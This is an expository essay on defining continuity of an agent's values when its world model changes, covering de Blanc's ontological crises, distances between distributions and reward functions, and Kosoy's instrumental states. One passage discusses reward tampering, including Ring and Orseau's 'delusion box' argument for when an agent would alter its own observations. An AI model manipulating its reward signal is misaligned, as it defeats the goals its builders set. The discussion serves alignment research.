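# Defining continuity of values over a space of world models

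## World models, utility functions and the translation problem

Continuity of values is the condition that a small change in an agent's picture of the world causes only a small change in what the agent values. In decision theory, an agent chooses actions using a world model, which predicts what each action leads to, and a utility function, which assigns numbers to the possible results according to how much the agent values them. Agents revise their world models as they learn. If the utility function refers to parts of the old model, a revision can remove those parts, and the agent then needs a rule for rewriting the function. Checking whether such a rule is continuous requires a measure of how far apart two models are. This measure is hard to define because the models may differ in how many states they have, what the states stand for and how the states change.

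De Blanc (2011) stated the problem precisely in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He calls a world model an "ontology", and an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its goal may have no clear meaning.

### World models as matrices

De Blanc works with finite state models, which have a finite set of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step, the agent sends out a motor symbol (its action), the model enters a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol (its observation). The new state depends on the previous state and the motor symbol, while the sensor symbol depends only on the current state. Both are partly random.

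With $n$ states, $m$ motor symbols and $s$ sensor symbols, the model consists of $m$ transition matrices of size $n \times n$, one for each action, and one $s \times n$ output matrix. Column $j$ of the transition matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes action $x$ in state $j$. Column $j$ of the output matrix $A$ holds the probabilities of the sensor symbols in state $j$.

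A heater makes a small example. Let the hidden states be cold and warm, the actions "heat" and "wait", and the sensor a crude thermometer that shows either 15° or 20°. One possible model is

$$T^{\text{heat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad T^{\text{wait}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

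Heating a cold room warms it with probability 0.8, a warm room left alone cools with probability 0.5, and the thermometer shows 20° in a warm room with probability 0.8.

De Blanc treats the motor and sensor symbols as fixed properties of the agent's body and does not compare models whose symbols differ. His framework therefore does not cover an agent with a new camera. He lists replaced sensors and motors among the open extensions, along with time steps of different sizes and continuous models. Everything else may change from one model to the next.

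### Temperature and diamonds

A utility function on the old model is a function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, where $O_0$ is the set of old states. For the heater, it might be $U(\text{cold}) = 0$ and $U(\text{warm}) = 1$. When the agent adopts a new model with states $O_1$, $U$ is undefined on the new states, since none of them is among its possible inputs.

De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The movement of atoms determines the temperature, and the temperature determines the utility, so the agent can compute utilities from atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all, so the agent can't compute the temperature from them as it did before.

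The article *ontology identification*, on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the same example of an agent that maximises diamond. Its programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and they write a utility function that counts carbon atoms with bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. When evidence for nuclear physics arrives, the common-sense response is to reinterpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons". An agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms cannot do this. Its simplest remaining explanation of the data is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the universe that contains this computer.

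Even the commonsense reinterpretation leaves open whether carbon-14 counts, since it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The old utility function could not distinguish the two isotopes, so whoever translates it has to decide. Part of the translation problem is therefore a question about values, which a better physical theory will not settle.

### The alternative of valuing only percepts

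One way to avoid translation is to define the utility function over sequences of percepts (what the agent's sensors deliver), since the sensor symbols stay the same when the model changes. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, maximises the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about its effects on the world, any reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may seek to manipulate the system that produces the signal.

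In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) reviews Ring and Orseau's formal version of the worry. They imagine a delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. If the box exists, an agent that uses it gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while an agent that leaves it alone gets some average reward $r < 1$. If there is no box, the agent gets at most 1. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists. The expected reward per step is at least $P$ for using the box and at most $rP + (1 - P)$ for not using it, so using it is better once $P$ exceeds $1/(2 - r)$. For $r = 0.5$ the threshold is two thirds, and the agent can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

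The percept-based approach has since become more flexible. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts. Some hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so they must treat the missing probability either as a chance of death, which means histories that break off need utilities too, or as ignorance. But changing the model never requires translating the utility function, because the histories are always made of the same symbols.

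How far does de Blanc's objection reach, then? Hibbard's own remedy suggests that the line is less sharp than it looks. His agent first infers the most probable model $q$ from its history $h$, and then values the history by averaging over what the hidden states may have been:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ runs over the possible sequences of hidden states. The result is again a function of the history, so the objection cannot be to functions of histories as such. It bites when the percepts are themselves what the agent values. And Hibbard's formula needs a function $u_q$ for whichever model $q$ the agent ends up with, which is the translation problem over again. He proposes to write the goal as specifications (descriptions, images, recordings) that the agent matches to structures in the model it has learned. He grants that they may match nothing, in which case the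 agent fails or keeps searching.

### Translating a utility function through a matching

De Blanc builds a map from the new states to the old ones, $\varphi: O_1 \to O_0$, and assigns each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. The translated utility function is the composition $U \circ \varphi$. The map has to run from new to old because $U$ accepts only old states.

He lets $\varphi$ be stochastic: it sends a new state to a probability distribution over old states. With $n_0$ old and $n_1$ new states it is an $n_0 \times n_1$ matrix whose columns sum to 1, and the utility of new state $j$ is the average $\sum_i \varphi_{ij} U(i)$. Suppose the heater agent discovers that its room has three states instead of two, and that the middle one corresponds equally well to cold and to warm. Then

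$$\varphi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the new states get utilities 0, 0.5 and 1.

Plainly not every $\varphi$ will do, since a perverse one could send warm to cold. De Blanc sets out three desiderata:

1. The structure of the two models should determine $\varphi$, and the labels on the states should play no part.
2. If the models are isomorphic, $\varphi$ should be an isomorphism.
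3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, $\varphi$ should nearly be an isomorphism.

Two models are isomorphic when they differ only in the naming or ordering of their states. The matrix $\varphi$ then pairs the states one to one and satisfies $\varphi T_1^x = T_0^x \varphi$ for every action $x$, and $A_1 = A_0 \varphi$, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. The first equation means that taking a step in the new model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then taking the step in the old model.

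The first two desiderata can conflict. Suppose a coin is in a sealed box, where no action can turn it and no sensor can reveal which side is up. Heads and tails play identical roles in the matrices, so swapping them is as good an isomorphism as leaving them alone. Structure alone therefore cannot determine which new state is heads, even if the agent values heads. This is an extreme case, but it shows that an agent may care about distinctions that are not reflected in the structure of its model.

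The third desideratum is the one that comes close to continuity, and de Blanc regards it as the relevant one, since an agent has no need to replace a model with an isomorphic copy. He argues that the old and new models describe the same reality, so each can be expected to resemble it, and hence each other. But "nearly" occurs twice in the desideratum, once for models and once for maps, and both uses presuppose a distance that he does not define in general. The closest he comes is a score for how badly each model simulates the other, which he minimises to choose $\varphi$. His argument from a common reality also needs a distance, and under that distance two things that are close to a third must be close to each other.

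### Metrics and pseudometrics

That property is the triangle inequality, and it is part of the definition of a metric. As *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) sets it out, a metric on a set is a function $d$ such that, for all $x$, $y$ and $z$ in the set,

- the distance $d(x,y)$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $x$ and $y$ are the same point;
- the distance from $y$ to $x$ equals the distance from $x$ to $y$ (symmetry);
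- a detour through $z$ is never shorter than the direct way, so that $d(x,y) \le d(x,z) + d(z,y)$ (the triangle inequality).

A pseudometric satisfies the same conditions except that distinct points may be at distance zero. The distance between world models should be a pseudometric because, for example, swapping the two states of the heater model changes the matrices but nothing that matters to de Blanc's first desideratum, so the distance between the two versions should be zero. By the triangle inequality, two points at distance zero have the same distance to every other point, so merging all such points turns the pseudometric into a metric.

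### Three distances between probability distributions

Every column of a model's matrices is a probability distribution, so it is natural to build a distance between models from distances between distributions. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten such distances. Three matter most here, and the same pair of distributions can illustrate all three. In a warm room, the old heater model gives the readings 20° and 15° probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the new model gives them 0.5 each.

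The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ assign to the same event. For a finite set of outcomes it equals

$$d_{TV}(\mu, \nu) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |\mu(x) - \nu(x)|.$$

In the example this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$. Total variation is a metric and lies between 0 and 1.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, is

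$$D(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \sum_x \mu(x) \log \frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}.$$

Lecture slides from the University of Illinois explain the divergence as the number of bits wasted by encoding data from $\mu$ with a code optimised for $\nu$. For the heater, the divergence depends on the direction. The documentation for the R package rinform (2018) uses the same pair of distributions and gives 0.278 bits from old to new and 0.322 from new to old. If the old model assigned probability 1 to 20°, the divergence from old to new would be 1 bit, and from new to old it would be infinite, because the new model assigns a positive probability to a reading that would have probability zero under the old one.

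The triangle inequality fails as well. For three models that give 20° the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the divergence from the first to the third is 0.737 bits. The divergences from the first to the second and from the second to the third are 0.208 and 0.133 bits, which total only 0.341. So the Kullback-Leibler divergence is neither a metric nor a pseudometric.

De Blanc builds his score from this divergence. A commenter in the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why he chose it, given that it is not symmetric. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the score adds the errors in both directions and is therefore itself symmetric. A more serious problem is that the construction does not guarantee the triangle inequality, which the argument from a common reality relies on.

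The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. It starts from a distance $\rho$ on the outcomes themselves, the ground distance, and asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Formally,

$$d_W(\mu, \nu) = \inf \, \mathbb{E}[\rho(X, Y)],$$

where the infimum runs over all joint distributions of $X$ and $Y$ in which $X$ has distribution $\mu$ and $Y$ has distribution $\nu$. In the heater example a probability of 0.3 has to move from 20° to 15°, so the distance is $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ degrees. With only two outcomes this always works: a pair of bounds in Gibbs and Su's review closes up, and the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation times the distance between the outcomes.

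The Wasserstein distance is a metric whenever the ground distance is a metric, but its values depend on the choice of ground distance, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) points out. Relabeling the thermometer in Fahrenheit changes the readings to 59° and 68°. The Wasserstein distance then rises from 1.5 to 2.7, while the total variation stays at 0.3.

With more than two outcomes, a change can be small under one distance and large under the other. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), total variation does not depend on how far probability would have to move. Certainty that a thermometer shows 20° and certainty that it shows 20.001° are at total variation distance 1, the maximum, but at Wasserstein distance 0.001. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (Madras and Sezer, 2010) gives an example of the reverse, a distribution with probability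 $1/n$ on the number $n$ and the rest on 0. As $n$ grows, its total variation distance from certainty of 0 shrinks like $1/n$, while its Wasserstein distance stays at $n \times 1/n = 1$. An agent that treats remote chances of enormous outcomes as negligible is in effect using total variation, and one that cares about the size of the outcome has reason to prefer Wasserstein distance.

All three formulas compare distributions over one shared set of outcomes. De Blanc holds the sensor symbols fixed, so the formulas can be applied to sensor readings once one has decided which old state's readings to compare with which new state's. The old heater model has two hidden states and the new one has three, so their transition columns have different lengths, and the formulas apply only after $\varphi$, or some substitute for it, has expressed both in the same states.

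## What a continuity requirement says

De Blanc's third desideratum, that nearly isomorphic models should get a nearly isomorphic map, becomes a testable condition once one writes the translation as a function. Fix the agent's old model and its utility function $U$, and let the new model $M$ vary. For each $M$, the translation gives a utility function $F(M)$ on the states of $M$. In de Blanc's method $F(M) = U \circ \varphi_M$, where $\varphi_M$ is the map that minimises his score. The translation is continuous at $M$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, for all models $M'$,

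$$d(M, M') < \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; D(F(M), F(M')) < \varepsilon.$$

The formula uses a distance $d$ between models and a distance $D$ between utility functions. Neither determines the other, so anyone who calls a translation continuous has to specify both.

### Pointwise, uniform and Lipschitz continuity

*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* sets out several grades of continuity for functions between metric spaces. Under pointwise continuity, $\delta$ may depend on the model $M$ as well as on $\varepsilon$. Under uniform continuity, one $\delta$ works for all models. Lipschitz continuity requires a constant $K$ such that $D(F(M), F(M')) \le K\, d(M, M')$ for every pair of models. A Lipschitz function is uniformly continuous (with $\delta = \varepsilon / K$), and a uniformly continuous function is pointwise continuous, but neither converse is true in general.

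The difference matters to an agent that refines its model step by step. Suppose the heater agent values a warm room by how long it will stay warm without heating. If the room cools with probability $p$ at each step, the expected time is $1/p$ steps. Let the distance between two models be the difference between their values of $p$. The function $1/p$ is continuous at every positive $p$, but revising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.49 changes the value by 0.04, while revising it from 0.02 to 0.01 changes the value by 50. Pointwise continuity guarantees that small enough revisions to any given model change the value only slightly, but no single threshold works for every model, so the agent can't fix one in advance.

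Uniform continuity gives it that threshold and also guarantees that if the agent's successive models get closer and closer to one another, its values do too. This holds even when the models approach something outside the space, as a series of finite models might approach an infinitely detailed one. Pointwise continuity does not guarantee this. For example, if an agent's estimates of $p$ are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, its models approach one in which the room never cools, while the value it puts on warmth grows from 10 to 100 to 1000 and so on.

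A Lipschitz bound also limits the change in value to a fixed multiple of the change in the model. The function $\sqrt{p}$ is uniformly continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 but not Lipschitz. Revising $p$ from 0 to 0.0001 changes the value by 0.01, which is a hundred times the change in $p$, and this ratio grows without limit as the revision gets smaller.

This matters most if the agent discards its old utility function after each revision and translates the already translated one at the next. The final values may then depend on the route, and the changes can add up. With a Lipschitz bound on each step, the total drift is at most $K$ times the total length of the route, so splitting a revision into smaller steps does not raise the bound. Under a square-root bound, a revision of size 0.01 made in one step changes the values by at most 0.1, but the same revision made in 100 equal steps could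 change them by $100 \times \sqrt{0.0001} = 1$. Even a Lipschitz bound does not limit the total drift if the route is infinitely long, as with steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. An agent can keep the changes from adding up by keeping its original model and always translating from there, if it can still match that model to a much later one.

### Two extreme distances

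Everything so far depends on $d$ and $D$, and a bad choice of either makes the requirement worthless. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro) proves what happens at two extremes. The points in the paper are the states of a single decision process, but the argument works for any set of points, including world models.

Suppose any two distinct models are at distance 1. With $\delta = 1/2$, the only model closer to $M$ than $\delta$ is $M$ itself, so every translation is uniformly continuous. A translation whose values stay within a bounded distance of each other is also Lipschitz. A translation that swaps cold and warm whenever the seventh decimal of some probability changes would meet the continuity requirement.

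Now let all models be at distance zero. Each model is then within $\delta$ of every other, however small $\delta$ is, so their values must differ by less than every $\varepsilon$. Only constant translations pass. (This assumes that $D$ is a true metric. If it is a pseudometric, the values may still vary among utility functions at distance zero from each other.)

The effects are reversed when the extremes occur in $D$. If all utility functions are at distance zero from each other, every translation is continuous. If all distinct utility functions are at distance 1 from each other, the values must stay exactly the same under small revisions, and the values can never change if the models form a connected space. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro prove a version of this for policies. If the states form a connected space and the actions are discrete, a continuous deterministic policy takes the same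 action in every state.

Less extreme distances can be uninformative too. For any translation $F$, defining $d(M, M') = D(F(M), F(M'))$ makes $F$ Lipschitz with $K = 1$. The same paper builds distances between states from value functions in much this way. That is reasonable for guessing the value of an unfamiliar state from a familiar one, but it would be circular as a defence of a translation.

Continuity requires models at distance zero to have exactly the same value. Suppose $d$ rounds all temperatures to the nearest degree. Two models that put a room at 20.1° and 20.4° are then at distance zero, so any translation that gives them even slightly different values is discontinuous. Choosing which models are at distance zero therefore limits what the agent may care about. The requirement has no content unless the distance can be justified independently of the translation it is meant to test.

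### Comparing utilities on different models

The distance $D$ also requires a way to compare utilities over different sets of states. The heater agent's utilities are (0, 1) on the old model and (0, 0.5, 1) on the three-state model, and one cannot subtract a list of two numbers from a list of three. One can compare the lists by matching the states, by using the observables that both models share, or by comparing the rankings of the agent's policies that the lists imply.

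Anbouhi, Mio and Okutan (2023), in *On Metrics for Analysis of Functional Data on Geometric Domains*, work out the comparison through a matching for functions on metric spaces. One of their examples is a social network whose members come and go, so that the function recording their preferences keeps changing its domain. They use correspondences, which are sets of pairs $(x, y)$ in which every point of either space occurs at least once. For utility functions $U$ on $X$ and $V$ on $Y$, their distance is the smallest value, over all correspondences, of

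$$\max\Big( \tfrac{1}{2} \sup |d_X(x, x') - d_Y(y, y')|,\; \sup |U(x) - V(y)| \Big),$$

where the suprema run over the matched pairs. In the heater example, let cold and warm be at distance 1 and put the middle state halfway between them. The middle state has to be paired with something, and its utility differs by 0.5 from that of both old states, so the distance is 0.5.

This is rigorous, but it needs a metric on the states of each model, which de Blanc's matrices do not provide. It also ignores the states' transitions and sensor readings. On the two-state heater, the utilities (0, 1) and (1, 0) are at distance zero, since pairing cold with warm preserves both the distances and the utilities. An agent that wants warmth would count as having the same values as one that wants cold. The matching therefore has to respect the transitions and sensor readings as well, though when two matchings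 tie, the choice between them can change discontinuously. Reusing the map $\varphi$ that produced the translation would not work either, because $U$ and $U \circ \varphi$ always agree perfectly when compared through $\varphi$, even if $\varphi$ sends warm to cold.

Hibbard's formula avoids the need to match hidden states between models by turning a utility function on hidden states into one on histories, which both models share. But the result mixes values with beliefs. Suppose cold and warm are equally likely before a reading, and have utilities 0 and 1. In the old heater model, a reading of 20° is worth 0.89, the probability that the room is warm, and a reading of 15° is worth 0.18. If the agent learns that the thermometer shows each reading half the time in a warm room, these values become 0.83 and 0.36. The value of the 15° reading has doubled, although the agent wants warmth exactly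 as much as before. The method also can't distinguish values that differ only over things that don't affect the readings. For a fair coin in a sealed box, valuing heads and valuing tails give the same number for every history.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and since both models share the actions and the readings, each can assign an expected utility to the same policies. This gives two rankings to compare, and one has to decide how much of the ranking counts. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders such measures from weak to strong. The weakest measures only how well the best choice under one function does under the other, while the strongest compares the utility values themselves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show how weak measures can fail. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has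 learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent still goes to A, but once A is out of reach, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. An agent with a new world model may well find that its favourite option was never available, so the lower ranks matter. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) accordingly compares how two functions rank all trajectories, the possible courses of events, instead of only the top ones.

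Rankings of policies also depend on beliefs, because a better forecast can change the ranking while the goal stays the same. To compare values alone, one has to express both utility functions in the same model and rank the policies there. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a sum of rewards, have studied this single-model comparison closely.

### Normalising utilities

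Two utility functions can look different and express the same preferences. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) starts from the standard result that expected-utility preferences determine the vector of utilities $u$ only up to replacement by $au + b$ with $a > 0$. An agent with utilities (20, 70) therefore acts just like one with utilities (0, 1). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the raw difference between two reward functions can therefore mislead. A reward function $R$ and its multiple $cR$, with $c > 0$, order all policies identically but can be arbitrarily far apart. The functions $\varepsilon R$ and $-\varepsilon R$ are arbitrarily close for small $\varepsilon$, even though they order the policies in opposite ways.

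When an agent makes a sequence of choices, shifting takes a more general form. A reward function gives a number $R(s, a, s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step. Potential shaping adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every reward, where $\Phi$ can be any function of states. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the optimal policies stay the same.

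The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, EPIC, removes the shaping first. It replaces $R$ by

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big],$$

where the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising $\Phi(s)$ lowers the first term and raises the average that corrects for it by the same amount. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, the coverage distribution, and takes $\sqrt{(1 - \rho)/2}$ as the distance. Correlation ignores scale and shift, so equivalent reward functions are at distance 0 and exactly opposed ones at distance 1.

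STARC, which Skalse and colleagues present as a whole family of distances, uses knowledge of the transitions. It removes shaping and also any redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of an action that leaves the expected reward unchanged. It then divides by a norm, a measure of overall size, and measures the distance between the results. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they order all policies the same way. The distance also limits regret, meaning the expected reward that an agent loses by following the wrong function. If $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

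$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le c \,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1, R_2),$$

where $J_1$ is the expected sum of rewards under $R_1$ and $c$ is a constant. A matching lower bound holds for the worst pair of policies.

Any two distances with both bounds are therefore within constant factors of each other, so switching between them changes $K$ but never makes a continuous translation discontinuous. For a fixed model, this largely settles the choice of distance between values. But the distance also depends on the model, because STARC takes its transitions from one environment, and a translation involves two. Skalse and colleagues recommend the environment where the reward function will be used, which here would be the new model.

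EPIC needs no transitions, but without them it cannot bound regret from below. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can do so in arbitrary environments, because in some environments the next state is random whatever the agent does, so regret is always zero. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates in larger environments are much rougher. In a simulated robot-arm task, their estimate was about 0.9 for two equivalent reward functions, when it should have been 0, and 1.7 for exact opposites. The estimates were in the right order, but they were too inaccurate to check a small $\varepsilon$.

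### The fault at indifference

Normalising creates a discontinuity of its own. If two states have utilities $(0, \eta)$, rescaling so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1 gives $(0, 1)$ for every positive $\eta$ and $(1, 0)$ for every negative $\eta$. A small change in $\eta$ from positive to negative therefore hardly changes the utilities but swaps the normalised values.

A better normalisation will not remove this jump. Under any reasonable topology (a specification of which points count as near), $u/n$ approaches total indifference as $n$ grows. But $u/n$ expresses the same preferences as $u$, so those preferences must be at distance zero from indifference. By the triangle inequality, all preferences are then at distance zero from each other, and every translation is continuous. Durand and colleagues therefore exclude the indifference point, which leaves a space shaped like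 a sphere. STARC keeps the point at the centre and sends all other reward functions to the surface, so the jump remains.

Schenone (2020), in *Final topology for preference spaces*, finds a similar dilemma for preferences that rank alternatives without intensities. He looks for the topology under which continuity in utilities and continuity in preferences always coincide. If total indifference is allowed, all preferences become, in effect, a single point. If no two alternatives may be tied, each preference is isolated from all the others, so no change of preference counts as slight.

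Once the indifference point is removed, we still have to choose a distance on the sphere. Durand and colleagues prove that for four or more options the ordinary angle is, up to scale, the only smooth (Riemannian) distance that treats all options alike and whose shortest paths between two views keep every preference the views share. Treating options alike is natural for candidates in an election, but less natural for the states of a world model, which a revision may split. For example, the angle between the utilities (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is 60 degrees. If the third state turns out to be two states of equal utility, the angle drops to 55 degrees, though both functions assign the same utilities as before.

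De Blanc's translation can do without normalising, because $U \circ \varphi$ has the same scale as $U$. Suppose the heater agent adopts a model with two states, each of which corresponds about equally well to cold and to warm, so that the translated utilities are $(0.5, 0.5 + \eta)$. On this scale, the functions for $\eta$ and $-\eta$ differ by only $2\eta$, so there is no jump. The agent's behaviour still flips at $\eta = 0$ if it has no other goals, but choosing the wrong state lowers its utility by at most $|\eta|$.

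Skalse and colleagues would object that a loss should be judged relative to what could have been gained, and here all of that is lost. For this reason their bound contains the range $\max J_1 - \min J_1$, and they criticise EPIC because its bound uses the overall size of the reward function instead. Their standard makes sense for a reward function with an arbitrary scale. But the small range of a translated utility function shows that the distinction the agent cared about has almost vanished from its world model. It therefore seems better to keep the inherited scale within a chain of translations, and to normalise only when comparing functions with unrelated origins. A claim of continuity for normalised functions should come with a lower limit $r$ on their original range. Above that limit, dividing by the range enlarges differences by a factor of at most $2/r$, provided the differences are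 also measured by their range.

### The type of a mismatch measure

The requirement so far assumes that $d$ takes two models and returns one number. *What's the Type of an Ontological Mismatch?*, a November 2025 blog post by Lorxus, questions this. Lorxus treats an ontology as a way of dividing a space of possible things and labelling the parts, and asks what information a measure of mismatch between two ontologies would need and what it should return.

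Lorxus leans tentatively towards a measure that depends on direction, because one ontology can be strictly finer than another. De Blanc's map shows why direction might matter. When an agent goes from two states to three, each new state can take the utility of the old state it came from, but when it goes from three to two, it may have to average over states that it valued differently. A symmetric distance hides this difference. Still, continuity is easier to work with when "close" means the same in both directions, and one can get a symmetric measure by adding the two directed ones, as de Blanc does with his errors. The directed measures can still be used to judge how much a particular revision loses.

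Lorxus leaves open whether distinct ontologies may be at distance zero, as relabelled models must be. Lorxus also leaves open whether the distance should be a number or something richer, such as a list of the regions where two ontologies disagree. Such a list would help diagnose a bad translation, but the definition of continuity needs a distance that can be "smaller than $\delta$".

The post's main argument is that the measure needs a third input, a probability distribution over the things that actually occur. Two ontologies may match on everything that exists and differ only on things that do not. If those things later appear, ontologies that looked identical turn out to be very different. Lorxus concludes that how much a mismatch counts should depend at least partly on whether the things it concerns exist. On this view, two ways of classifying carbon-14 would hardly differ in a world that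 contained none.

The coverage distribution is already an input of this kind for the reward distances, and researchers disagree about how to set it. Skalse and colleagues criticise an earlier distance, DARD, with an example of three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. DARD assigns them a nonzero distance, although no policy does better than any other under either function. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible transitions, because those transitions may become possible when the agent moves to another environment.

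The case for including situations an agent considers impossible is stronger if the agent revises its world model, since it may later decide they are possible. Such an agent can also create things that don't yet exist. For example, an agent that maximises diamond could manufacture carbon-14 diamonds in a world that had none. Weighting mismatches by what exists now would miss this case, so it seems better to weight them by what the agent could bring about under any model it takes seriously.

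Wider coverage weakens the guarantee, however. The regret bound that Gleave and colleagues prove for EPIC is proportional to a factor that measures how thinly the coverage distribution is spread over the transitions the agent will actually make. With uniform coverage, this factor can be as large as the number of combinations of state, action and next state, which is 40,000 for a grid of 100 cells and four actions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) observes that in such a grid, an agent that can only step to neighbouring cells will make fewer than 400 different transitions. Spreading the coverage evenly over those alone makes the factor at least a hundred times smaller, but the bound then stops applying if the agent finds out that it can jump to cells that aren't neighbours.

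## Distance measured by predictions

One can compare world models that have no hidden states in common by their predictions, because they still share observables. On this proposal, two models are close if they assign nearly the same probabilities to the agent's future sensor readings, whatever policy it follows. Computing this distance doesn't require matching hidden states between the models, and renaming or reordering those states doesn't change it.

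*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) builds a theory of reward on this idea. Its agents care about things they don't directly perceive. For example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, but she usually doesn't see the result. Kosoy wants such a reward to have a meaning in every world model from the start, which would make de Blanc's translation unnecessary.

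### Instrumental states

A hidden state such as "warm" is only a label inside one model. Kosoy replaces it with an instrumental state, which consists of everything the agent could observe from that point on. The definition is recursive, starting from a single zero-step instrumental state that contains no predictions. For each action, an $(n+1)$-step instrumental state gives the probability of each possible next observation and the $n$-step instrumental state that follows that observation.

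In the old heater model, a warm room shows 20° at the next step with probability 0.8 if the agent heats and 0.45 if it waits. For a cold room, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.1. The one-step instrumental states are the points (0.8, 0.45) and (0.66, 0.1) in a square whose axes are the two probabilities. The two-step state also includes predictions for the step after that. If the agent waits in a warm room and reads 20°, the room is still warm with probability 0.89, so the next pair of probabilities is (0.78, 0.41).

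Points between warm and cold represent uncertainty. An agent that thinks the two equally likely is at the midpoint, (0.73, 0.275) in the one-step square. More generally, Kosoy proves that a weighted average of instrumental states gives the same predictions as a lottery between them with those weights. She also proves that two instrumental states that give the same predictions under every policy are the same point.

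A finite state model like de Blanc's specifies how states change but not which state the world is in. It therefore corresponds to a single point in Kosoy's space only when combined with the agent's current beliefs about the state.

### Giving later steps less weight

Let $d_n(\mu, \nu)$ be the largest total variation distance, over all policies, between the distributions that $\mu$ and $\nu$ predict for histories of $n$ steps. Kosoy instead defines it as the most that an affine function with values from 0 to 1 can differ between the two points. (An affine function's value at a midpoint is the average of its values at the ends.) The definitions agree because, by one of her lemmas, every such function is the average score of some $n$-step experiment. For the warm and cold heater states, the one-step distance is 0.14 or 0.35, depending on the action. Waiting gives the larger value, so $d_1 =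 0.35$.

An infinite instrumental state is a sequence of $n$-step states, one for each $n$, in which forgetting the last step of each gives the one before. Kosoy gives the space of these sequences the inverse-limit topology. In this topology, models converge to a limit exactly when their $n$-step predictions converge for every fixed $n$, with no requirement that all horizons converge at the same speed. The metric

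$$d_\lambda(\mu, \nu) = \sup_n \lambda^n d_n(\mu, \nu), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

produces the same topology. It discounts a disagreement that takes $n$ steps to show by $\lambda^n$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, two models that agree for 100 steps are less than 0.00003 apart, however wildly they differ afterwards.

Every $\lambda$ makes the same functions continuous, but whether a function has a Lipschitz bound, and how large the bound is, depends on $\lambda$. Suppose an agent waits, and values each reading of 20° at $0.8^t$, where $t$ is the time of the reading. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the value changes by at most 8 times the distance. With $\lambda = 0.5$, no multiple is large enough, because the distance discounts late disagreements faster than the agent discounts late readings.

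### Rewards as experiments

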